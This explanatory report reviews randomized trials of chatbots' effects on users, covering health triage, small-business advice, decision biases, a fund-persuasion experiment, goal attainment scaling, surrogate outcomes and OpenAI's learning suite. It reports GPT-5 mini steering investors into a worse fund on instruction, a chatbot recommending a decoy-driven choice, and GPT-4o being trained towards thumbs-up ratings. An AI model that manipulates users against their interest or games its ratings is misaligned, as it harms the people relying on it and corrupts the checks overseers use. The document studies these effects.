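Google has run a much larger trial with people's own symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The others asked follow-up questions before suggesting a diagnosis. For 517 people who had also reported a diagnosis from a clinician, doctors checked whether it was among the chatbot's five suggestions. The clinician's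 diagnosis was on the list for between 72% and 78% of people whose chatbot had asked follow-up questions, clearly more often than for people who had led the conversation.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for much of what users leave out, even without a newer model. But Breda and colleagues graded only the chatbot's diagnosis and not what people did about it, so the trial doesn't show whether users can pick the right suggestion from a list of five. The chatbot's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

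In another Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial ran from November 2025 to May 2026, and all the chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some people got an ordinary chatbot, while others got one that took them through a series of steps, including a list of questions for the doctor. With the structured version, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% with the ordinary one. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones.

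Both differences favour the structured chatbot, but the patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two ratings measure different things. Patients may also feel well prepared when they are not. The analysis covers only 802 of the 5,960 people randomized, because most of the rest never started a conversation, and the researchers got two-week follow-up answers about just 95 conversations. The trial therefore can't show whether the appointments went any better.

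Tests of newer models without human users have had mixed results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and others in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of cases people could manage at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that such results are partly due to how researchers set the questions. In one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0% of 112 psychiatric cases, GPT-5 in 45.5% and GPT-5.4 in 42.9%. All three recognised all the most urgent cases, but on average they overestimated urgency. The Oxford participants tended to underestimate it, with or without a chatbot.

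Medical training may help people use a model, but the evidence on this also conflicts. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* was a trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a pilot trial, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams with a model were no faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies than teams without one. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer.

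### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4 and worked through WhatsApp. Columbia Business School reports that their businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to internet cafés, and that the control group received training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit for roughly two and a half months. The trial took place between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and February 2024, by which time the researchers had written up their results.

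On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on either. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the effect differed by how well businesses were doing at the start. Owners whose businesses were doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done more than 15% better. Both comparisons are fair because owners of weaker and stronger businesses alike were randomly assigned to get the adviser or not. The 15% gain should still be treated as tentative, although the summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), reports it without the "may".

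Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The researchers think the owners differed in which suggestions they acted on, and that weaker owners more often followed generic or misleading advice. For example, if a chatbot suggests both cutting prices and finding a cheaper supplier, an experienced café owner may know that her customers don't care much about price, while a struggling one may cut her prices and lose money on every cup. Participants in the Oxford trial also had trouble choosing between a chatbot's suggestions.

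This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the trial didn't randomize which advice owners followed. The control group also complicates the result, because it received a training guide instead of the AI adviser. If the guide helped struggling businesses more than successful ones, the adviser could appear to harm struggling businesses when it was only less useful to them than the guide. A third group with neither would have settled whether the adviser did harm.

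This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support and software, where the least experienced workers gained most from AI. A support agent can see within minutes whether a suggested reply solved the customer's problem, while a café owner may lose money for weeks before discovering that a price cut was a mistake.

### Four common biases

Another way to judge decisions is to check whether they change for reasons that shouldn't matter. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) ran this check with 3,793 UK and US adults in August 2025. Its paper, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), describes four biases. People may stick with a plan because they have already paid for it (sunk cost), or judge a decision by how it happened to turn out (outcome bias). An irrelevant number may shift their estimates towards it (anchoring), and an inferior option may make a similar one look better (the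 decoy effect).

For outcome bias, participants imagined being a taxi driver. An accurate app told them that 11% of drivers arrive late at the airport by one route and 15% by another. They had taken the first route, and half of them learned that the passenger had missed the flight. One unlucky trip shouldn't change the choice of route next time, so BIT measured the bias like this:

outcome bias = share switching to the worse route after a missed flight − share choosing it after a smooth trip

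Participants in the first arm had no AI. Those in the second could click to consult "Pip", a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those in the third had to consult it before answering. In the fourth, Pip encouraged participants to think the problem through instead of telling them the answer. The table compares the first and third arms.

| Bias | Size without AI | Size after consulting Pip |
|---|---|---|
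| Sunk cost | 29 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Outcome bias | 32 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Anchoring (median estimate of US births per day) | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy effect | Not found | Larger than without AI |

The taxi result is the most convincing of these. The anchoring result is less convincing because a chatbot can simply supply the number of babies born each day in the United States. In the sunk cost scenario, people chose between a hotel room they had already booked and a better library room that was free. Some had paid the hotel the full $300. The others had paid only $30 and still owed $270, so they could also save money by switching. Part of the 29-point gap may therefore reflect that sensible reason to switch rather than the sunk cost fallacy.

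Pip made the decoy effect worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a $125 subscription to both the online and print editions. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for the same $125. Pip could identify the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, and still recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

The version of Pip that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce the sunk cost effect, and it reduced outcome bias less than the ordinary version did. In the school trials, by contrast, pupils did better with a tutor that withheld answers than with one that gave them, but those pupils had to take an exam without the tutor. BIT also gave everyone two new problems, about gym classes and a cinema ticket, to answer without Pip. The arms did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that either version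 taught people to avoid these biases.

Attrition makes all these results less certain. Among people who began the study, 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult Pip and 65% of those with the reflective version. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, so impatient people may have been more likely to quit. If they are also more prone to snap judgements, their absence would make Pip look better than it was.

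### A chatbot that promotes one of two funds

The chatbots in all these trials were meant to help the user. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) instead instructed GPT-5 mini to promote one of two index funds, which track a market index. They chose the fund at random, so it was sometimes the worse one. The researchers, at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, ran the experiment online in April and May 2026.

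Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value:

final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

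Market growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which is better. An investor who pays in 50 units each time gets 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 times market growth from Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 times from Fund B, so A is better. With payments of 100 units, the figures are 89.18 and 91.18, so B is better. The two funds return the same amount at payments of about 66.7 units. Even a very cautious investor has no reason to choose the worse fund for a given payment, because it returns less however the market moves.

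Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The experiment directly tests whose interest an assistant serves, because it separates the chatbot's ability to identify the better fund from its operator's instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, for 1,000 randomly drawn payments, it was right 99% of the time, so inability can't explain why most investors ended up in the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it. The model, the funds and the investors' task were the same in both conditions. Only the instruction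 differed, and it changed the share of good choices by about 53 percentage points. An exam on financial knowledge couldn't detect this effect, because both versions of the chatbot would do equally well on it.

The comparison between the two columns is the firmest result, because the fund each adviser promoted was random. Comparisons between rows are a little weaker because Greubel and colleagues ran the different kinds of advice on different days. The groups were therefore not perfectly balanced, though adjusting for background made little difference. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the chatbot and the professionals both promoted the worse fund, the chatbot's lead could easily be due to chance.

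Chatbot advice led some investors who would have chosen well alone to pick the worse fund. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. Some of those who chose B without advice may have done so because it has the lower management fee, which is the figure people are used to comparing. Among those for whom Fund A was better, only 28.1% chose it without advice, compared with 74.4% when a chatbot promoted it and 85.6% when that chatbot came from the bank. Honest advice from the same chatbot would therefore greatly help investors who would choose poorly on their own.

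The chatbot's conversations scored 6.22 out of 9 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.73 for human advisers, and this difference accounted for much of the chatbot's greater success. But GPT-5 mini scored the conversations, some of which it had partly written itself.

Investors had very little at stake. With payments of 50 units, choosing the worse fund cost them about three pence on average, and could have cost at most about nine pence on average. People may reasonably follow a chatbot's advice without checking it when checking would save them three pence. They might be more careful with a pension, although small fee differences are easy to overlook there too and add up to a lot of money over 30 years.

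Telling investors that the bank had an interest in their choice had no detectable effect on how much they discounted a chatbot's advice, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to. The warning was vague, however. Investors learned that someone would earn a bonus depending on which fund they picked, but not which fund or how much. A notice that the bank earns £2.50 if the customer picks Fund A might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which openly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's ability to sell them.

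## Outcome measures and trial designs that test benefit to the user

In the fund experiment, the better choice for the investor could be calculated. Most people who use a chatbot want something harder to measure, such as a calmer evening, a better job or an end to a quarrel. To learn whether an assistant helps these users, a developer needs a measure that reflects what they want and a trial design that can show whether the assistant changed that outcome.

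### From usage to the user's own goals

The table starts with the cheapest measures and ends with the most telling.

| Measure | When results arrive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage, such as messages and return visits | Within hours | Whether the time did users any good |
| Ratings and choices between replies | Within hours | Faults that users enjoy or can't see |
| Mood after a chat | Within hours | Whether the relief lasts |
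| Later behaviour, such as seeing friends | After weeks | Whether users wanted the change |
| Objective performance, such as an unaided exam | After weeks or months | Anything the examiner left out |
| Progress on goals the user set beforehand | After months | Harm outside those goals, including harm to other people |

Relief that lasts only an hour still has value, but it isn't evidence about the next six months.

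Later behaviour is more informative, especially when researchers can measure it from records such as bank statements, which don't depend on what participants think researchers want to hear. Records can still be hard to interpret. For example, a new father who sees his friends less may be spending his evenings as he wants.

Objective tests can measure something the user doesn't care about, such as how well a tenant writes letters when he only wants his boiler fixed. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users in advance what they want and checking later whether they got it.

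### Goal attainment scaling

Kiresuk and Sherman (1968), in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, proposed a way to measure benefit to patients at a mental health centre in Minneapolis. The patients had very different problems, and clinicians objected to judging them all by the same questionnaire. One complained, "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", referring to a personality test.

In goal attainment scaling, clinicians write down a patient's goals before random assignment and describe several possible results for each. The expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2. Someone who took no part in the treatment does the scoring later, so the descriptions have to be concrete. In a chatbot trial, users would set the goals themselves. A man who wants to phone his mother more often might expect to manage one call a fortnight (0). A call every week would be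 better than expected (+1), and no calls would be the worst likely result (−2).

A formula then combines the goals into one score, here in the form used by *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome*:

T = 50 + 10 × Σwx ÷ √(0.7 × Σw² + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

Here x is the result for each goal, w is the weight the person gives it, and Σ means "add up over all the goals". A score of 50 means that things went as expected overall. Suppose the man also wants to run five kilometres and apply for new jobs, and gives all three goals a weight of 1. He scores +1 for the calls, 0 for the run and +1 for the applications:

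Σwx = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2

√(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8 ≈ 2.19

T = 50 + 20 ÷ 2.19 ≈ 59

The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between a person's scores on different goals, since someone who does well on one will often do well on the others. Dividing by the square root puts people with one goal and people with five on the same scale, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the assistant arm averages 53 and the comparison arm 50, the effect is about 0.3 SD.

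### Easy goals, changed goals and goals the assistant shaped

People may set themselves easy goals. If they do so before random assignment, the goals will be equally easy in both arms on average, so the comparison will stay fair. But if nearly everyone scores +2, the trial can't detect a difference. The formula also treats the step from −2 to −1 as equal to the step from 0 to +1, although going from no calls to one a month may matter more to the man's mother than going from two to four.

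Some goals also become impossible or stop mattering. *Operationalizing goal setting as an outcome measure in trials* (Tenison, Lloyd and colleagues, 2024) describes rules for handling these goals in a trial that uses a related method to test a new kind of care for Parkinson's disease. If a participant's dance class closes, the researchers leave that goal out. If the participant misses the class because of an injury, the researchers record a low score, because the injury is part of how that person is doing. An assessor who doesn't know which care the participant received follows up every three months. An assessor who knew could excuse more failures in the group they hoped would do better.

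The hardest problem for a chatbot trial is that the chatbot can change users' goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people to set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions, while the most elaborate used a language model to give suggestions and feedback. People with the elaborate chatbot wrote much more specific goals but were about half a standard deviation less inclined to act on their plans. Perhaps they had realised how much work the goal would take, which could be useful, or perhaps the goal no longer felt like their own. A chatbot could also steer people towards goals that are easy to reach. Researchers should therefore record everyone's goals before anyone in the trial uses the chatbot.

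Benefit is harder to measure when participants change their goals during the trial. Suppose a woman wants a promotion but, after a month of conversations with an assistant, decides she would rather leave and become a teacher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers still disagree about how to define a person's welfare when the person's values change. Researchers can measure her progress toward the original goal, ask whether she is glad she dropped it, and compare the share of people in each arm who dropped their goals. If the assistant's users drop their goals at twice the rate, that is worth knowing even if researchers can't determine how many were right to do so.

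There is also little evidence that goal scores predict other good outcomes. Tenison and colleagues say the evidence that such measures are valid is limited. *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure* studied a hospital mental health programme and found that clients' goal ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they adjusted to life in the community. The ratings were more valid when clients made them than when therapists did. This supports letting users score their own progress, though users will usually know which trial arm they are in, which could bias their scores.

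*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reports a chatbot trial that used goal attainment as its outcome. Half of 268 students at a UK business school were given an AI coach from November 2019 to August 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Over the ten months, average goal attainment rose from 26 to 41 points with the coach and from 27 to 35 without it. Only 75 of the 134 students with the coach and 73 of the 134 without it answered all eight surveys. The groups lost similar numbers of students, but students who had given up on their goals may have been less willing to keep reporting on them.

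### Scoring AI by human flourishing

A user could meet all of his stated goals and still sleep badly or neglect his children. Some researchers therefore want to judge AI by a fixed list of things that make a life go well, whether or not the user mentioned them.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a benchmark that grades models' replies on seven dimensions, including relationships, health, finances, character and faith. The pass mark is 90 out of 100 on every dimension, and no model reached it. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh would have an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of about 73.

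Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but they measure the quality of a chatbot's replies, not what happens to the people who read them. The two can differ widely. In the Oxford medical trial, the models named a relevant condition far more often than the people using them did.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring people's lives instead. They list six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would combine questionnaires with records such as sickness absence, and divide the change in the total by the cost:

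return on flourishing = (flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) ÷ resources invested

A product would also have to avoid pushing any important dimension below an agreed threshold or causing an unacceptable loss to any affected group. In one hypothetical example, AI raises an office's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but the staff have less autonomy and find less meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it, however good the financial return.

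That rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it would catch harms that don't show up in an average, but it needs careful statistics. Checking six dimensions in four groups of people requires 24 tests for a loss. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a harmless product would trigger at least one false alarm about 46% of the time.

The formula compares people before and after use, so it would have credited Therabot with improvement that the waiting-list group also had. Ruan and colleagues do say that evaluators should compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, and they call for trials in which some people abstain from AI. Dividing by cost can also favour trivial products. An app that adds 1 point for $1 per user scores twice as high as one that adds 10 points for $20, although most people would rather have the 10 points.

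Someone also has to choose the dimensions and their weights. An atheist may not want an assistant to attend to their spiritual life, while a religious user may mind if it doesn't. Ruan and colleagues want those affected to help set the weights, and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in a trial. Until someone does, a shared list of dimensions seems better suited to spotting harm than to ranking products. A trial could use participants' own goals as the primary outcome and use the list to check for serious losses.

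### Validating a quick measure

Developers can't wait six months for the result of every change, so they need a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for the slow one. Experience in medicine shows that a surrogate chosen by common sense can mislead.

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but more people died. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the comparison of two of the drugs with a placebo covered 1,498 patients. The researchers stopped it early, after an average of ten months per patient, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

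Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports* that a good surrogate has to pass two tests. People who do better on the quick measure should also do better on the slow one, and treatments that improve the quick measure more should improve the slow one more. The extra heartbeats failed the second test, which is the one that matters for choosing between treatments.

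Checking whether a quick measure predicts a slow one requires many trials that measured both. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes how researchers plot each trial as a point, with its effect on the quick measure against its effect on the slow one. They then fit a line and calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the slow measure that is explained by effects on the quick one. An R² near 1 means that a trial's effect on the quick measure predicts its effect on the slow one well.

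The Turkish school trial provides two tests of whether a chatbot's effect on practice scores predicts its effect on exam scores. Plain chat raised practice scores by 13.7 points and lowered exam scores by 5.4, while the tutor version raised practice scores by 36.1 points and left exam scores about the same. Two results are too few to establish how the effects are related, but neither gives any reason to trust practice scores as a predictor.

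Blood pressure is a good surrogate outcome in drug trials. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes, heart failure and deaths. Surrogates used in cancer trials are much less reliable, as 52% had a low correlation with survival and only 23% had a high one. Even a good surrogate may fail for a new kind of treatment, so a measure that works for chatbot maths tutors might not work for companion chatbots.

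*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a ranking of evidence for a surrogate endpoint, from weakest to strongest: a plausible mechanism, a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across individuals, and agreement between the two across randomized trials. OpenAI's argument that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful provides only a plausible mechanism, the weakest kind of evidence.

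### What technology companies have learned about surrogates

Economists often combine several short-term measures into a surrogate index. They use past data to find a formula that predicts a long-term outcome, such as loneliness after six months, from short-term measures, such as loneliness and evenings spent with friends in the first week. In a new trial, they apply the formula to each participant and compare the average predictions between arms.

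*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions needed to estimate a slow outcome from quick measures. The treatment must affect the slow outcome only through the quick measures, and the relationship between the quick measures and the slow outcome must be the same in the new trial as in the old data. Chatbot trials easily violate the first assumption, because people keep using the chatbot after the first week and the later conversations also have effects.

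*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time, though always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant. When the prediction supported a launch, the 63-day result agreed 79% of the time. The predictions missed about a third of the changes that worked, but they never supported a change that proved significantly harmful.

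*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Most of the experts thought that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run. This supports using this week's usage to predict next year's. It is much weaker evidence that usage predicts benefit to users, because the long-run outcomes were also mostly business measures.

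The experts also warned that companies could game such measures. A company might find that people who are active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people would be active on day seven, but this would no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. Return visits could become unreliable in the same way if a chatbot ended each conversation by promising a surprise tomorrow.

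Pooling hundreds of small trials can also make a worthless surrogate look good. If one arm of a trial happens to get more cheerful people, they may both rate the chatbot higher and report less loneliness, so the two estimated effects will move together even if the chatbot did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial in half and estimating the effect on the surrogate in one half and on the later outcome in the other. Chance differences between the arms are then unrelated across the two halves.

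Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Few chatbot trials have measured both a usage metric and a later outcome.

### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Does offering a feature help? | Offer it to a random half of users |
| Does an update help or harm over months? | Hold it back from a random group |
| Does a feature help the people who use it, if everyone can already get it? | Encourage a random half to use it |
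| Can users manage without the assistant? | Take it away, then test them |
| Would existing users be better off without it? | Pay a random half to stop for a while |
| Is a new version at least not much worse? | Test against a margin of harm set in advance |

The simplest design is usually to offer a feature to randomly chosen users, and the result helps a company decide whether to launch it. A company can also hold back an update, so that almost everyone gets the new version while a small random group keeps the old one for months.

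Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook randomly chose some users to see feeds with fewer safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and their content views were up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A company that had stopped the test at one month might have removed the safeguards for good. However, keeping an old version running for comparison is expensive, and if the update is better, the company has denied some users a better product.

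When a feature such as study mode is already available to everyone, a company can remind a random half of its student users about it and let all of them choose whether to use it. Suppose 50% of the reminded students use it and 30% of the others do. Dividing the difference in exam scores by 0.20, the difference in usage, gives the effect of using study mode, as long as the reminder doesn't also prompt students to open a textbook. Sending the other half a neutral reminder would help account for that. This design would also suit people who refuse to work without AI, like many of METR's developers, because nobody has to give it up.

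Researchers who test people without the assistant should wait some weeks before the test if they want to measure lasting effects. They can also test people with the assistant to see whether those who learned more on their own also use it better.

### Ruling out harm

A company releasing a cheaper or faster version of a chatbot may only need to know that it isn't much worse for users, which a non-inferiority trial can test. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new version passes only if the confidence interval for the difference between versions rules out a loss larger than that margin.

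In the UK friendliness trial, the friendlier versions changed emotional health by −0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.06. If the researchers had set a margin of 0.15 SD in advance, they could have ruled out a loss that large, but they could not have ruled out a loss of 0.05 SD. Ruling out a loss of a preset size is a much stricter standard than finding "no significant harm", because a small trial could easily miss serious harm. With 50 people per arm, the interval extends about 0.39 SD on either side of the estimate.

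Carelessness is more dangerous in a trial meant to rule out harm than in an ordinary test of benefit. If half the participants never open the chatbot, any harm it does will look half as large, and the version being tested may pass for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore also estimate the effect on people who used it.

Small losses can also add up. Ten updates could each leave users 0.05 standard deviations (SD) worse off than the last and still pass a test that allows a loss of up to 0.10 SD, but together they would leave users 0.5 SD worse off. To prevent this, a company could compare its chatbot every few updates with a much older version or with a group that has no chatbot.

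### How many people a trial needs

By the usual formula, rounded, a trial needs 16 ÷ d² people per arm for 80% power, where d is the effect size in standard deviations (SD). That is about 178 per arm for an effect of 0.3 SD and 1,600 for 0.1 SD. Most of the lasting effects on loneliness and well-being that chatbot trials have found are nearer 0.1 than 0.3 SD, so trials with 100 people per arm will usually miss them. The same formula gives the size of a non-inferiority trial if d is the margin and the two versions are equally good. If 20% of participants will drop out, researchers need to recruit 2,000 per arm to finish with 1,600.

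Encouragement designs need far more participants. If the reminder raises use by 20 percentage points and using study mode raises scores by 0.1 SD, the difference between the arms is only 0.02 SD. Detecting it takes 16 ÷ 0.02² = 40,000 people per arm. A large company can easily send that many reminders, but collecting 80,000 exam scores is much harder.

Even these trials are too small to detect rare harms. A trial with no suicide attempts among 1,600 users still could not rule out a rate of about one in 530 (3 ÷ 1,600). Detecting a doubling in the rate of a crisis that normally affects one person in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people per arm.

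Only a company with a very large user base could run a comparison of that size, by withholding an update from several hundred thousand people and counting signs of crisis in both groups. It would have to use the same method to count them in each group. It would also need a source other than the conversations, such as a survey, because a warmer version might lead people to disclose more suicidal thoughts without causing any. Individual reports of harm are still useful as warnings, because investigators can learn what to count from a few similar cases.

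### When the model changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change during a trial. In Sierra Leone, the pupils' tutor switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks. The comparison with the control classes was still fair, but the result is the effect of using the two models in sequence, not of either one alone.

Researchers can prevent the model from changing during a trial by fixing the version, as Kirk and colleagues could because they ran the model themselves. The result then clearly applies to one version, but it may be a version that nobody uses by the time the study is published. Researchers can also recruit people in monthly waves and randomize within each wave. If the effect is similar before and after an update, it probably depends on something the versions share, such as a rule against giving pupils the answer. Differences between waves are harder to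 interpret, because pupils who join in January may differ from those who join in September.

Testing a particular version makes sense for a developer about to launch it, but it is usually more useful for a school or regulator to know whether a tutor design works across several models.

### Consent and privacy

Users in an ordinary A/B test seldom know they are in one. Not telling them is easy to defend when a company compares two reasonable versions and looks only at data it already holds, but much harder when the company suspects one version is worse for users or wants to know whether they are depressed.

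Asking for consent changes who takes part, and people who know a study's purpose may change their answers because of it. A company can reduce this effect on answers by asking users to join a long-term panel for well-being studies and explaining that it will sometimes vary how the assistant behaves without announcing each change. Members would have to be able to leave at any time, and the company should tell them afterwards what it tested.

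Participants should also know what the trial measures. Someone who joins a study of loneliness may assume it will test whether the chatbot made people less lonely, when the researchers only plan to count return visits. Medical trials have this problem too. Manyara and colleagues searched for a trial report that properly described telling participants about the use of a surrogate outcome and found none, so they adapted a passage from a published trial plan.

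The most informative measures are also the most private. A user's list of goals may include leaving a husband or hiding a drinking problem from an employer. Ruan and colleagues propose keeping workers' answers confidential and giving employers only combined results, but even an average can reveal a lot in a team of four. An outside research group could hold the answers and give the company only the differences between the trial arms, so that it never learns what any one user wrote.

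If a questionnaire is completely anonymous, nobody can contact a participant who reports suicidal thoughts. Researchers who ask about suicidal thoughts therefore need a way to reach participants and someone qualified to contact them, and they should explain this before anyone answers.

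## How developers and regulators use trial evidence

Chatbot companies are well placed to run large trials because they already have users and can change what each one sees. Their most ambitious plans are in education.

### OpenAI's own measure of learning

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. OpenAI says the suite has five components.

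| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches by default |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in students' chats and label features such as engagement |
| Quality graders | Score whether the student achieved their aim and whether the model taught well |
| Longitudinal graders | Track changes in the same student's chats over time, such as persistence |
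| Standardized measures | Test abilities such as memory and critical thinking before, during and after use |

The system instructions change how the chatbot behaves but don't measure anything, and the classifiers and graders assess conversations. Only the standardized measures test students directly. Outsiders developed and validated these measures, but students take them inside ChatGPT. Schools can also add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations.

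OpenAI argues that a new measure is needed because most trials give students one fixed tool for a short time and then look at a test score or an essay. Such a trial would miss it if a student remembered more that week but became less persistent or less willing to study without being told to. This complaint is fair, since the Turkish and Harvard researchers both tested students right after they had practised. But a longer trial with an ordinary exam would address much of it, as the five-month programming course in Taipei showed.

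Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is more skeptical. Its writer, a self-described "bit of a cynic", questions the validity of any measure that a company invents to show that its product works. OpenAI announced the suite alongside its study-mode trial, which had found a clear gain in only one of two subjects. However, OpenAI published that disappointing result, and two universities helped build the suite.

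OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models, which poses a more serious risk. If it adjusts ChatGPT until the graders give higher scores, the scores will rise whether or not students learn more. Thumbs-up ratings similarly became a poor check on GPT-4o after OpenAI trained the model to get more of them.

Pupils' conversations with Gemini in Google's Sierra Leone trial are hard to interpret. Ghahramani reports that the share of pupils' questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, and takes this as proof that pupils wanted to understand the mathematics. But Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, so pupils may have learned that asking for the answer didn't work. Only the separate mathematics test could measure whether they had learned more mathematics.

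### Twenty thousand Estonian students

OpenAI is checking the suite in Estonia through AI Leap, a national programme that gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT designed for learning. A student who requests an essay about Greek gods first gets a question about what the essay is for. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomized trial with about 20,000 students. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, the University of Tartu is running the trial with Stanford and OpenAI and combining students' chat logs with standardized tests.

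The trial has no published results on learning yet. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026, and OpenAI (2026) has committed to sharing them publicly. Axios' article on the suite, *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact*, pointed out that without long-term results, teachers and students can still only guess at ChatGPT's effect on learning.

These descriptions leave out what the trial randomizes. AI Leap covers all 154 upper secondary schools in Estonia, and Apolitical reports that the country wanted every student to have the same access. The researchers may therefore be comparing versions of the app, or students who got different amounts of encouragement to use it. Comparing versions would help OpenAI improve the app, but it couldn't show whether students would have learned more without the app.

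Low use could also make an effect harder to detect. By March 2026, about two months after the launch, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. Weekly users were therefore fewer than one in five of all students. If only they gained, and by 0.10 SD, the average for all students would rise by less than 0.02 SD.

Early reactions to the app conflict. About 900 students tried it before the launch, and Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions. But *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report, gives an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents, and a net promoter score of −27.5. That score is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it. Poor ratings don't show that the app teaches badly, since students facing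 a deadline may resent a tutor that won't write their essays.

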